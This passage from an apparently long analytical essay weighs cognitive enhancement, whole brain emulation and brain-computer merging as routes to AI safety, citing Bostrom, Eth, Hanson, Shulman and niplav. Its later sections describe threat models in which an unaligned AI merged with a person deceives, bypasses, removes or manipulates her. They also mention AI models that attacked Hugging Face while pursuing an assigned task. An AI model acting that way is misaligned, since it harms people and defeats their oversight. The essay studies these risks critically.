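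He mentions Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a job that can't go faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that enhancement doubles the speed of half the work in alignment and nine-tenths of the work in capabilities. Alignment research would then go 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.3, times as fast as before, and capabilities research would go 1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast.

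The kind of enhancement matters. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment gains most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also gains from a large number of fairly intelligent ones. When a reader of *New cause area* claimed that a charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic if true, but that humanity especially needs more "very very smart people". By the reasoning of his second essay, removing lead might even help capabilities research more than alignment. It would still be worth doing, because children's health matters far more than a slight change in the pace of AI. But an enhancement programme that people defend only as a way to reduce AI risk can't be justified that way if it helps capabilities research more than alignment.

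### Risks that grow with time and risks of a single step

All this assumes that it is bad for AGI to arrive sooner. Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), complicates that assumption. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth in the next century than in the next decade. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as the one to superintelligence. Making the transition faster doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. How well prepared people are when they make the transition matters more.

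If the state risk is *s* per year, superintelligence arrives after *T* years and the step risk is *p*, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *s*)^*T* × (1 − *p*). Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20% step risk, and that forty years of work by enhanced people would cut this to 10%. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, the world has about a 96% chance of lasting the forty years, and the total risk is 13.5%, so waiting is better. If the state risk is 1% a year, that chance falls to 67%, and waiting is worse than building now, even if the enhanced people eliminated the step risk.

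By this formula, if more intelligent people developed superintelligence in half the time and were equally well prepared for it, the total risk would fall slightly, because the world would spend fewer years exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. But if preparation depends partly on treaties and persuasion, which take years however intelligent the researchers are, the world would be less prepared when superintelligence arrived, and the step risk would be higher.

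*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map for teaching at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists ways that enhancing human intelligence could lower or raise the risk. It could help people work out how to control a superintelligence, but it is also itself a path to superintelligence. The map connects both considerations with Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, under which people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce existential risk. The principle can't settle whether enhancement would make AI safer, because applying it requires already knowing which kind of technology enhancement is.

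Estimates of the state risk are also shaky. Bostrom considers it low compared with the step risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, Kenzi Amodei disagrees and points to the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If civilisations tend to destroy themselves at about humanity's stage, the years before superintelligence may be more dangerous than Bostrom thinks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes, in line with the formula, that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise. The paper mentions that cognitive enhancement could reduce AI risk during a delay, but also warns of a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up in the meantime and that AI developers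 could later use all at once.

Bostrom's more recent work is less favourable to a long wait. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he now finds that the best delay is usually months or single-digit years. He bases this on the expected lifespan of people who would otherwise die within decades but whose lives a superintelligence might greatly extend. A longer delay is worthwhile only if safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because very fast research soon lowers the risk anyway, and with very slow research, waiting achieves little. An advocate of enhancement could reply that it might raise slow progress to that speed. But most of today's adults would die during a fifty-year delay, and someone who gives great weight to their lives will need a very large reduction in risk to accept it, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will need much less.

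Benson-Tilsen estimates that getting a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point, though he admits that some of the assumptions behind this are questionable.

### Whether more intelligent people would want to stop

Intelligence could also affect whether people want to build AGI at all. AGI developers promise cures for diseases, longer lives and material abundance. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of geniuses were already providing these things, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI and developers would find it harder to justify building it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, makes the same argument. It also suggests that enhanced people might be better at designing treaties and social norms even if they couldn't solve alignment.

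One reader of *New cause area* disagreed, arguing that people are building AGI because they think they can and because they expect it to arrive sooner, cost less and need less sleep than any human, not because they fear a shortage of geniuses. Another doubted that society would give up AGI even if enhancement showed that people could do without it. Benson-Tilsen conceded that he was "quite uncertain on this point" and that someone should investigate what would make capabilities researchers quit. The abundance argument seems most relevant to governments and the public, since a company that expects AGI to make it rich would still have that motive if medicine improved.

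Benson-Tilsen also hopes that AI researchers would see the danger if they were more intelligent. He says people who understand exponential growth well become afraid of a pandemic after the first thousand cases, while others wait until it surrounds them. He recognises that even very intelligent people deceive themselves when their salaries depend on it, but he thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. For example, someone who knows how viruses spread will pull her arm away from a needle that has just been in an HIV patient, even though she has never seen the virus.

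More intelligent people may still build dangerous AI, even if they understand the risk. Altman wrote publicly about the danger of superintelligence in 2015 and went on to lead one of the main companies trying to build it. A person can understand the danger and still build AGI because she thinks less careful people will otherwise do it first. More intelligence might help her understand this race better without helping her escape it. Benson-Tilsen offers a social remedy, which assumes that more capable people would agree that nobody should build AGI. Today's developers can dismiss critics who know less about AI than they do, but they would find it harder to dismiss a large number of people who were obviously more capable and better informed about AI.

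One reader of the second essay assumed, for the sake of argument, that their own IQ was 145. About 11 million people would then score higher, yet almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were doing nothing about existential risk from AI. Ten years ago they might not have thought about it, but that is now a weak excuse. The reader concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, depends surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, making people more intelligent might do little to fix humanity's main weakness while creating harder strategic problems.

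Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits, he said, would still achieve more if they were more intelligent. He thinks intelligence can also make up for missing traits, but that this takes a lot of extra intelligence and a culture with the right ideas. He also questioned the figure of 11 million, which assumes that IQ scores worldwide average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so that about one person in 740 is above 145. With an average of 90, which he called only a rough estimate, the number falls to about one million. The reader's later estimates were several million, and all of them depend on patchy data from different countries.

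The exact number matters little, because even if only a small share of very intelligent people work on AI risk, that share can be much larger than the share of everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world work on AI risk and that 300 of them are among the five million people with IQs above 145. That is 60 per million of the most intelligent, against fewer than 0.1 per million of everyone else. Almost no very intelligent people would be working on the problem, but they would still be hundreds of times more likely to do so than other people. The same might be true of capabilities research. Determining whether enhancement would help safety or capabilities more would require comparing how the chances of working on each rise with intelligence, and nobody in the discussion had such figures. Still, the scarcity of very intelligent people working on AI risk counts against the hope that enhanced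 people would more or less automatically see the danger and act on it. If that happened at an IQ of 145, it would be visible by now. It might happen at 175, but too few people have IQs that high to tell.

### People who are cleverer but no wiser

Benson-Tilsen's second essay compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. The strength would do little harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but it would be disastrous otherwise. Researchers can try to increase intelligence because IQ tests make it fairly easy to measure. One reader called this the best argument against amplification, because there is no comparable test of wisdom and, even if one existed, collecting enough data with it would take far too long.

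The first users of enhancement might also be unusually reckless. Benson-Tilsen points out that people who ignore the reasons for caution about enhancement may also ignore the reasons for caution about AI. A small first generation of enhanced people could form a close community, share the same blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust its judgement. In his first essay he answers that wisdom is a difficult cognitive skill, which more intelligence should help people acquire. He replies to nearly every objection that more intelligence would help. If society steers its most intelligent people into dangerous work, for example, he considers that a hard problem that will take intelligence to solve. But intelligent people don't always work on the problems that need them, as AI risk seems to show.

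The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more general argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They think it is usually easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which would bring weapons of mass destruction within reach of more and more people, and only a few of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly engineered virus if able to, and that each person decides independently. The chance that at least one will release it is about 0.1% if a thousand people have the ability, and about 63% if a million do.

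Persson and Savulescu concluded that faster cognitive enhancement would make things worse unless moral enhancement came with it. By moral enhancement they meant strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They believed both traits were partly biological, so drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them alongside education. They also suggested that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe, because the few people most likely to misuse new weapons would be the least likely to volunteer.

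They and Benson-Tilsen both start from the premise that harm is easier than help, but they reach opposite conclusions. Who is right depends on whether people can already cause the disaster in question. If they can, more intelligence adds little to their power and could do a lot for prevention. But if nobody can cause it yet, more intelligence also brings the disaster closer. That is the case with superintelligence as long as nobody knows how to build it, so the shared premise gives Benson-Tilsen less support than he hopes.

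In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris replied to Persson and Savulescu that much wrongdoing rests on false beliefs, so cognitive enhancement would often improve people's conduct. Racists, for instance, typically hold false beliefs about other people, which education and clearer reasoning can correct. Harris also objected that a treatment that made it impossible to act badly would take away the freedom that gives acting well its value. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who is naturally kind is no less free than someone who has to struggle against cruelty, so making a person kinder needn't make her less free.

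Harris is persuasive about prejudice, but a highly intelligent terrorist may have few false beliefs that education could correct. However, Persson and Savulescu mostly had deliberate misuse in mind, and AI could cause a catastrophe without it. A well-meaning developer who overestimates her safety measures could release a misaligned superintelligence. She needs caution and a willingness to hear that she is wrong more than she needs extra altruism.

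One reader of *New cause area* proposed that charities could offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement. This would be less coercive than a legal requirement, but the reader admitted that someone would have to decide what counts as moral enhancement. It also wouldn't reach people rich enough to buy cognitive enhancement on its own.

### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

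If Harris is right, more intelligent people should behave better towards one another, and economists have tested a narrow version of that claim. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Garett Jones collected results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance exam. Universities differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that intelligence caused the extra cooperation.

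Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran a more controlled experiment at the University of Warwick, published as *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). Participants first took Raven's matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns. The economists then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise similar, and members of each group played repeated games with one another for money. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

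With those rules, a pair plays four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48, or 192 units each. A player who defects at once gets 50 units in the first round instead of 48, but if the other then defects for the rest of the game, she can expect only 50 + (3 × 25), or 125. Cooperating is the better choice for people who look beyond the next round and expect their partner to do the same.

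The two kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined. Small differences in how players responded to a partner's earlier cooperation built up over many rounds. When the economists grouped players by personality, agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but only temporarily. Intelligence mattered most in games where a quick gain led to a later loss.

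Proto and his colleagues later compared separated groups with groups that mixed higher and lower scorers. The mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall, with lower scorers gaining somewhat more than higher scorers lost. But higher scorers were less forgiving in mixed groups than among themselves, apparently because their partners made more mistakes. If enhanced and unenhanced people had to live together, the unenhanced might benefit but be treated less patiently.

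These experiments support Harris up to a point, because intelligence helped people sustain cooperation without any change in their morals. But they don't show that intelligence made anyone kinder. The more successful players were better at pursuing their own long-term gain, a skill that would also help companies run a price-fixing cartel. The economists also sorted people by their existing intelligence rather than raising anyone's. Their participants were mostly students playing for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about people with IQs of 175 or about decisions that could end in extinction.

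How far the findings apply to AI developers depends on how long the developers expect to keep dealing with one another. When the economists lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, the higher-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the others. Two steady cooperators could still expect to earn 96 units each, compared with 75 for an early defector, but they could expect fewer future rounds in which to benefit from cooperating. Two laboratories that publish safety research or share warnings about accidents every few months are in something like the longer game, and more intelligent leaders might do better at it. But if both believe that the first to build superintelligence will win everything, they expect one decisive round with no chance to retaliate afterwards.

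## The case for copying human brains before building other advanced AI

Copying an adult scientist's brain would avoid the wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up, because the copy would start with the scientist's training and character. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it would be safer to emulate human brains before anyone builds AGI in another way. The argument works only if the copy is faithful in the respects that matter for safety, which is a stricter requirement than it may seem. (Whether the copy would also be the same person is a separate question.)

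### From a brain to a running copy

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists the technical requirements for emulating a brain, which include a detailed scan, a model of the neurons, enough computing power, and a simulated body and surroundings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still uses the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

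Current methods require a dead brain. For electron microscopy, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, then cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve individual synapses, the connections between neurons. It can also label proteins that look alike under an electron microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical analysis from 2026, estimates that scanning a human brain with expansion microscopy would cost perhaps $4 billion. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a type nobody has built yet. The author made many of the paper's estimates with an AI's help.

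Software then traces each neuron through the images to produce a connectome, or wiring diagram, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. This used to be the most expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron, or about 300 billion hours if scaled to a whole human brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut important error rates at least tenfold, and that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging.

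The wiring diagram doesn't show what each neuron does with the signals it receives. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that the diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to fill such gaps by experimenting on neurons in the laboratory and refining the model until it was good enough. Eth doubts this would work, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and may work differently in a dish. He thinks researchers will need nanoscale probes that can record many neurons in a living brain.

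Learning is harder still to model. Neurons respond within milliseconds, but synapses change over minutes, days and weeks, and a destructive scan captures only one moment. Most models leave out these changes. A human emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories.

Running the model would also be expensive. The 2026 analysis estimates that one emulation with fairly detailed neurons would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. Renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour. The chips would have to synchronise after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so the author doubts that an emulation could run much more than five times as fast as a brain.

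Finally, researchers would have to compare the copy with the original. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest checking whether the model predicts recordings not used to build it, and whether it behaves like the original when connected to a body. Both tests are difficult to do for a human brain because existing methods can record single neurons in only tiny parts of it, and the scan destroys it. A month of conversation with friends wouldn't show how the copy would behave after several years as software.

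### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years, but they still have no faithful emulation of its brain. The most advanced model reproduces basic movements but can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

Fruit flies have provided better evidence that wiring reveals function. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a working model from this kind of map. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and took the strength of each connection from the wiring, scaled by a single constant. Even this crude model could predict which neurons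 respond to a stimulus and identify pathways involved in feeding and grooming. The result may not carry over to people, because flies' brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the function of a mammal's cortex.

In March 2026 the head of a startup, Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for food. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Virtual sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Software converted the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "turn left", and a separate model of the fly's body, which could already walk and groom, carried them out. A simple script that made the body groom when dusty,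 feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced a very similar video, so the video can't show whether the brain model was doing anything fly-like.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly, as a work in progress. The episode led Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, to call for agreed tests of whether an emulation has succeeded. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

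Eon's model lacked the fly's nerve cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, in *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, more than any other brain map so far. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demos whose code he could examine didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber could play only the track it had trained on.

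The mouse work is larger but less like a copy. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, about a seventh of the number in a mouse's brain, and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reports that the researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections. They couldn't have copied one animal's wiring, because the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre. The simulation shows that a supercomputer can run a biologically detailed model of this size, but not that anyone can transfer what a particular mouse has learned, such as the way through a maze.

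The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. By 2025, experts had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Copying brains first would therefore probably require AI developers to wait.

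### Why a faithful copy might be safer

Eth argues that a brain emulation would be safer than an AGI designed from scratch, partly because it would already care about things like fairness and happiness as much as the person who was scanned. Nobody knows how to specify these values for an AGI built from scratch. Psychologists could also screen an emulation with methods they already use on people. Even a malicious emulation would be less dangerous than a malicious AGI designed from scratch, at least at first. Billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world, and the brain's messy structure would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

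Emulations could then work on aligning stronger AI. Eth would like society to choose intelligent and ethical people to upload, preferably from many cultures. Many copies working at high speed could do more research than the originals and give an AI far more feedback about human judgement. He also thinks emulations could make Musk's idea of connecting AI to the brain workable, because engineers could connect an AI to a virtual brain without surgery, and a fast enough emulation might keep up with the AI.

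For this purpose a copy needs the original's conscience and judgement as well as her knowledge, and must keep them through years of work. Eth expects minor copying errors to be tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances. The 2026 analysis agrees that thinking and speech are robust, since people can keep both after losing large amounts of brain tissue. But antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can change how someone feels and learns. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent but have a different personality. That would be worse for safety than an obvious failure, because its operators might trust it.

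Even a perfect copy of an honest scientist might not stay trustworthy, because the scientist has never had to live as software alongside thousands of duplicates, with influence over the future of humanity. According to the 2026 analysis, developers can also inspect the internal workings of language models much more easily than those of a brain. And if the emulations made themselves more intelligent, each change would risk changing their values. Eth hopes they would refuse changes that might turn them into people they didn't want to be, but they would have to recognise those changes in advance.

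The benefits also depend on speed. Eth relies on an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, one emulated researcher could do a thousand years of thinking in a year. At five times human speed, each hour of her thinking would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 to employ a senior human expert. Better hardware could narrow the gap, as could distillation, in which developers train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. But a network trained only to reproduce a person's behaviour is a simulation in the roadmap's sense, so distillation could remove the main reason to trust the copy.

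### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that research on emulation might first produce what Eth calls neuromorphic AGI, an AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without copying anyone's brain. Suppose neuroscientists discover how the cortex learns but not how people come to care about one another. A company could immediately use that discovery to build a capable AI with no compassion. The system could be as hard to understand as a brain, and therefore harder to align than an AI that people had designed from scratch. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AGI the most dangerous of the three routes.

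Eth accepts this and concludes that AI first becomes less safe as it becomes more like a brain, then much safer once it is similar enough to have human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy are more optimistic about partial resemblance and list human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches to AI safety. The disagreement is partly about whether human values come with the brain's general design or depend on details that only a faithful copy would preserve. If human values depend on those details, the by-product is more dangerous, and researchers would probably also spend longer knowing enough to build it but not enough to copy a person.

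Eth proposes speeding up work on nanoscale probes because he thinks emulation needs them more than brain-inspired AI does. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that emulation doesn't need nanotechnology, better probes would give emulation less of an advantage. For now, the by-product risk from emulation research may be small. The 2026 analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to progress in AI. The risk would grow if AI progress stalled and developers turned to the brain for ideas.

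### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom also argues that successful emulation would only postpone the main danger. The design of the human brain limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, while an AI designed from scratch has no such limit and would probably end up more powerful. Building emulations first would therefore mean two risky transitions, one when the emulations arrived and another when the stronger AI did. If people built the stronger AI first and survived, they would have much less to fear from emulations later.

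Suppose, with invented numbers, that building superintelligence directly carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk, but that their help cuts the later risk from superintelligence to 15%. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765, so the total risk rises to 23.5% even though superintelligence has become safer. To reduce the total risk, emulations would have to cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 11%, which is 1 − (0.80/0.90).

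Eth thinks they could. He expects the first transition to be fairly mild and the emulations to be much better at alignment than biological researchers. If they cut the second risk to 8%, the total would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.92), or 17.2%, which is lower than 20%. But that figure applies only if emulation succeeds. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then (0.70 × 17.2%) + (0.30 × 40%), or about 24%. With the other figures unchanged, the attempt reduces the risk only if the chance of producing brain-inspired AI is below about 12%.

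Poorly copied emulations with distorted values would make the transition to brain emulation more dangerous and give less reliable help with the later transition to other advanced AI.

### Many copies in competition

Eth's plan assumes that society chooses whom to upload. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world in which employers mostly make that choice. Once renting an emulation costs less than hiring a person, emulations multiply quickly and take over nearly all work. Competition favours the most profitable minds, and employers adjust those minds to make them more profitable still. According to Eth's summary, Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. On weaker evidence, Hanson also expects them to be more law-abiding, better at coordinating and more concerned with preparing for disasters.

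Those traits would help them avoid building a misaligned AI. But Eth points out that fiercer competition could also lead companies to treat AI safety as a luxury. Hanson's economy could also run on copies that are less faithful than Eth's safety plan requires. An employer who rents a copied engineer cares whether she designs good bridges, and may not mind if copying has weakened her affection for strangers. Employers could therefore settle for copies that are faithful enough to do the work but not faithful enough to be safe. And even if every emulation obeyed the law, people would still have lost almost all their economic importance.

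In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of copied brains whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, until each group behaved like a single organism. For example, a copy might agree to be deleted after finishing a task if it identified with hundreds of others made from the same person. Such groups could be better at global coordination, perhaps including agreeing not to build dangerous AI. They could also become powerful enough to override everyone else's values.

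Faithful copying only partly guards against this. The first copies would have an ordinary person's reluctance to die, but selection could then favour those with less of it. Any distortion in the original scan would also appear in every copy made from it.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, while computers were still slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. The 2026 analysis estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 human emulations, which would rule out a sudden population explosion on today's hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. This fits Bostrom's concern, because researchers who understood the brain well but lacked a good scan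 could build brain-inspired AI instead of an emulation.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought much would depend on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and developing it openly would make it safer. But if attackers can easily steal computing power, they could use it to run their own emulations, and publishing the technology might help them. This danger hardly depends on how faithful the copies are, because attackers could run many emulated hackers on a stolen computer whether or not the emulations kept the personalities of the people they came from.

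## The case that merging presupposes the safety it is meant to provide

Brain emulation comes with a list of steps, from preserving the tissue to running the copy, but merging with AI has never had one, as niplav complained in 2021. niplav searched online and asked in two places where people discuss alignment, but found no explanation of how joining a person to an AI would make the AI safe. This seemed worrying to niplav because a whole company, Neuralink, rested on the idea. A reader then recommended Urban's essay about Neuralink, which mostly describes how merging would feel. niplav remained unconvinced because the essay doesn't make clear how merging would work.

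Nobody appears to have filled the gap since. In a 2023 online discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, someone asked whether connecting AI models to brains could help the models understand human values. One participant replied that merging was still "under-defined" and that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI to aim at any chosen goal, whether or not it understands what people value. Buterin's essay of the same year puts the technologies in order, and Sutskever said in 2025 what he wants a merge to achieve, but neither explains how a link would change the goals of an AI that didn't already care about people. Musk's reasoning hasn't changed much either. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he plans to make more implants in 2026 so that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. The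 implants are meant to make people more capable and would not change the AI.

A missing plan might still turn up. The sceptics' more serious claim is that any plan would face the same dilemma.

### Whether the AI is already aligned

In a comment that a reader quotes under niplav's essay, Carl Shulman called the idea of creating aligned AGI through a brain interface "quite dubious", because people would already need an aligned AGI to link with.

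Suppose a woman is thinking of merging with a very capable AI. If the AI already pursues what she wants, she is safe without an implant and can tell it what she wants. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argues that an AGI trying to help would understand speech very well, and that slow human thinking limits the partnership more than a slow connection does. She might still want to merge for other reasons, such as curiosity or a longer life, but then she can wait and ask the AI to develop the technology. Shulman expects advanced AGI to produce whole brain emulation quickly, and he thinks emulation would be far more powerful than any brain interface.

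A person who merges with an unaligned AI has connected herself to a system whose goals differ from hers. Whenever she could stop it, it has a reason to mislead her about what it is doing, work around her or get rid of her. An implant that writes to her brain would also let it manipulate her directly. She therefore has to trust the AI more before making a closer connection.

Sutskever more or less accepts this, since he wants AIs that care about sentient life to come first and a merge to follow. The dilemma is a bigger problem for Musk, who expects the merge itself to keep the AI on people's side.

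Shulman's advice to wait is less reassuring for people who have no say over the AI. An AI can be aligned with the company that owns it and indifferent to everyone else, and the company might never offer them the chance to merge. If people lose their influence before the technology arrives, they may have no way to demand it. Merging early could therefore affect how power is distributed even if it did nothing about misaligned goals.

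The dilemma also leaves out partly aligned AIs. An AI that runs a hospital's budget might share nearly all of the managers' aims, hide nothing from them, and still misjudge how much patients care about being near their families. A manager who understood its reasoning could correct it, and a close link to the AI might help her do this. But she would be using the link to supervise the AI, and niplav objects that a keyboard allows the same supervision at a slower pace.

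### What the dilemma assumes about the AI

niplav assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning a system that always picks whatever action it expects to score best on its goal. This is partly for convenience, because niplav finds the mathematical descriptions of other kinds of system unsatisfactory. An AI could turn against its human partner without being a perfect maximiser, but several things would have to be true of it:

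- It has a goal that differs from hers and lasts long enough for her interference to matter.
- It understands that she can interfere, and it plans well enough to do something about it.
- It has some way to deceive, bypass or remove her that costs it less than putting up with her.

An AI that needs the signature, bank account or hands of the person it is merged with has a good reason to keep her, at least until it finds a substitute. The two might therefore work well together for years without giving her any evidence about what the AI would do once it no longer needed her.

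The argument is much weaker if the AI is a tool with no lasting goals. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has no goal that would lead it to hide anything from the biologist who uses it. If she merged with a thousand such programs, every goal in the combined system would be hers. Through the merge, she would also give the programs the aim they need to do anything useful.

AI tools without goals wouldn't seize power anyway, so merging with them doesn't remove the danger of misaligned AI. Merging could protect someone only from AIs that other people build, and only if she and her tools could compete with them. Developers also have a commercial reason to turn tools into agents that work for days without supervision. Even a short-lived goal can cause trouble. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still working on a task people had given them.

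The dilemma therefore means that we cannot expect to make a dangerous AI safe by connecting it to a person, but it is no reason to deny people better tools.

### The shrinking human share

Another objection is that the human part of a merged mind would soon be too small to matter. Some supporters of merging make this point themselves. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended connecting brains to computers, so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence rather than oppose it. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed and suggested using microscopic robots that communicate wirelessly with neurons. But he conceded that merging would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. Crediting Moravec, he wrote that a hybrid brain would eventually be 99.999…% nonbiological, making the biological part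 "pretty trivial".

De Garis concludes from the same trend that merging is pointless, while Chalmers takes it as a reason to leave the biological brain behind.

Steady growth can produce Kurzweil's figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine part of a hybrid starts with as much processing power as the brain, and that its power doubles every year. After *n* years the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + 2^*n*), which is about 0.1% after ten years and less than 0.001% after seventeen.

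But a small share of the processing does not have to mean a small share of the control. The owner of a large company does almost none of its work, yet she can close it down because her managers, the banks and the courts will act on her decision. A tiny biological part could likewise direct an enormous machine part if the machine part reliably did what the biological part wanted. Getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. The argument from proportion shows that the person would lose a struggle with the rest of her merged mind, but it gives no independent reason to expect a struggle.

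The difference in speed makes her position riskier. Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits are 100 million times faster than the brain's. If thinking sped up by the same factor, which is far from certain, the machine part could do as much thinking in one second as she does in more than three years. She could still set broad aims, but she would have to trust the machine part with nearly every decision.

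Kurzweil isn't troubled by any of this, because he regards machine intelligence as a product of human intelligence and thinks that people can shape it to reflect their values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". But nerve gas is also a product of human intelligence, so a human origin doesn't ensure that a technology will serve human values. Whether the machine part keeps human values depends on how people build it, and Kurzweil doesn't say in his reply how they should.

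### Competition without a hostile AI

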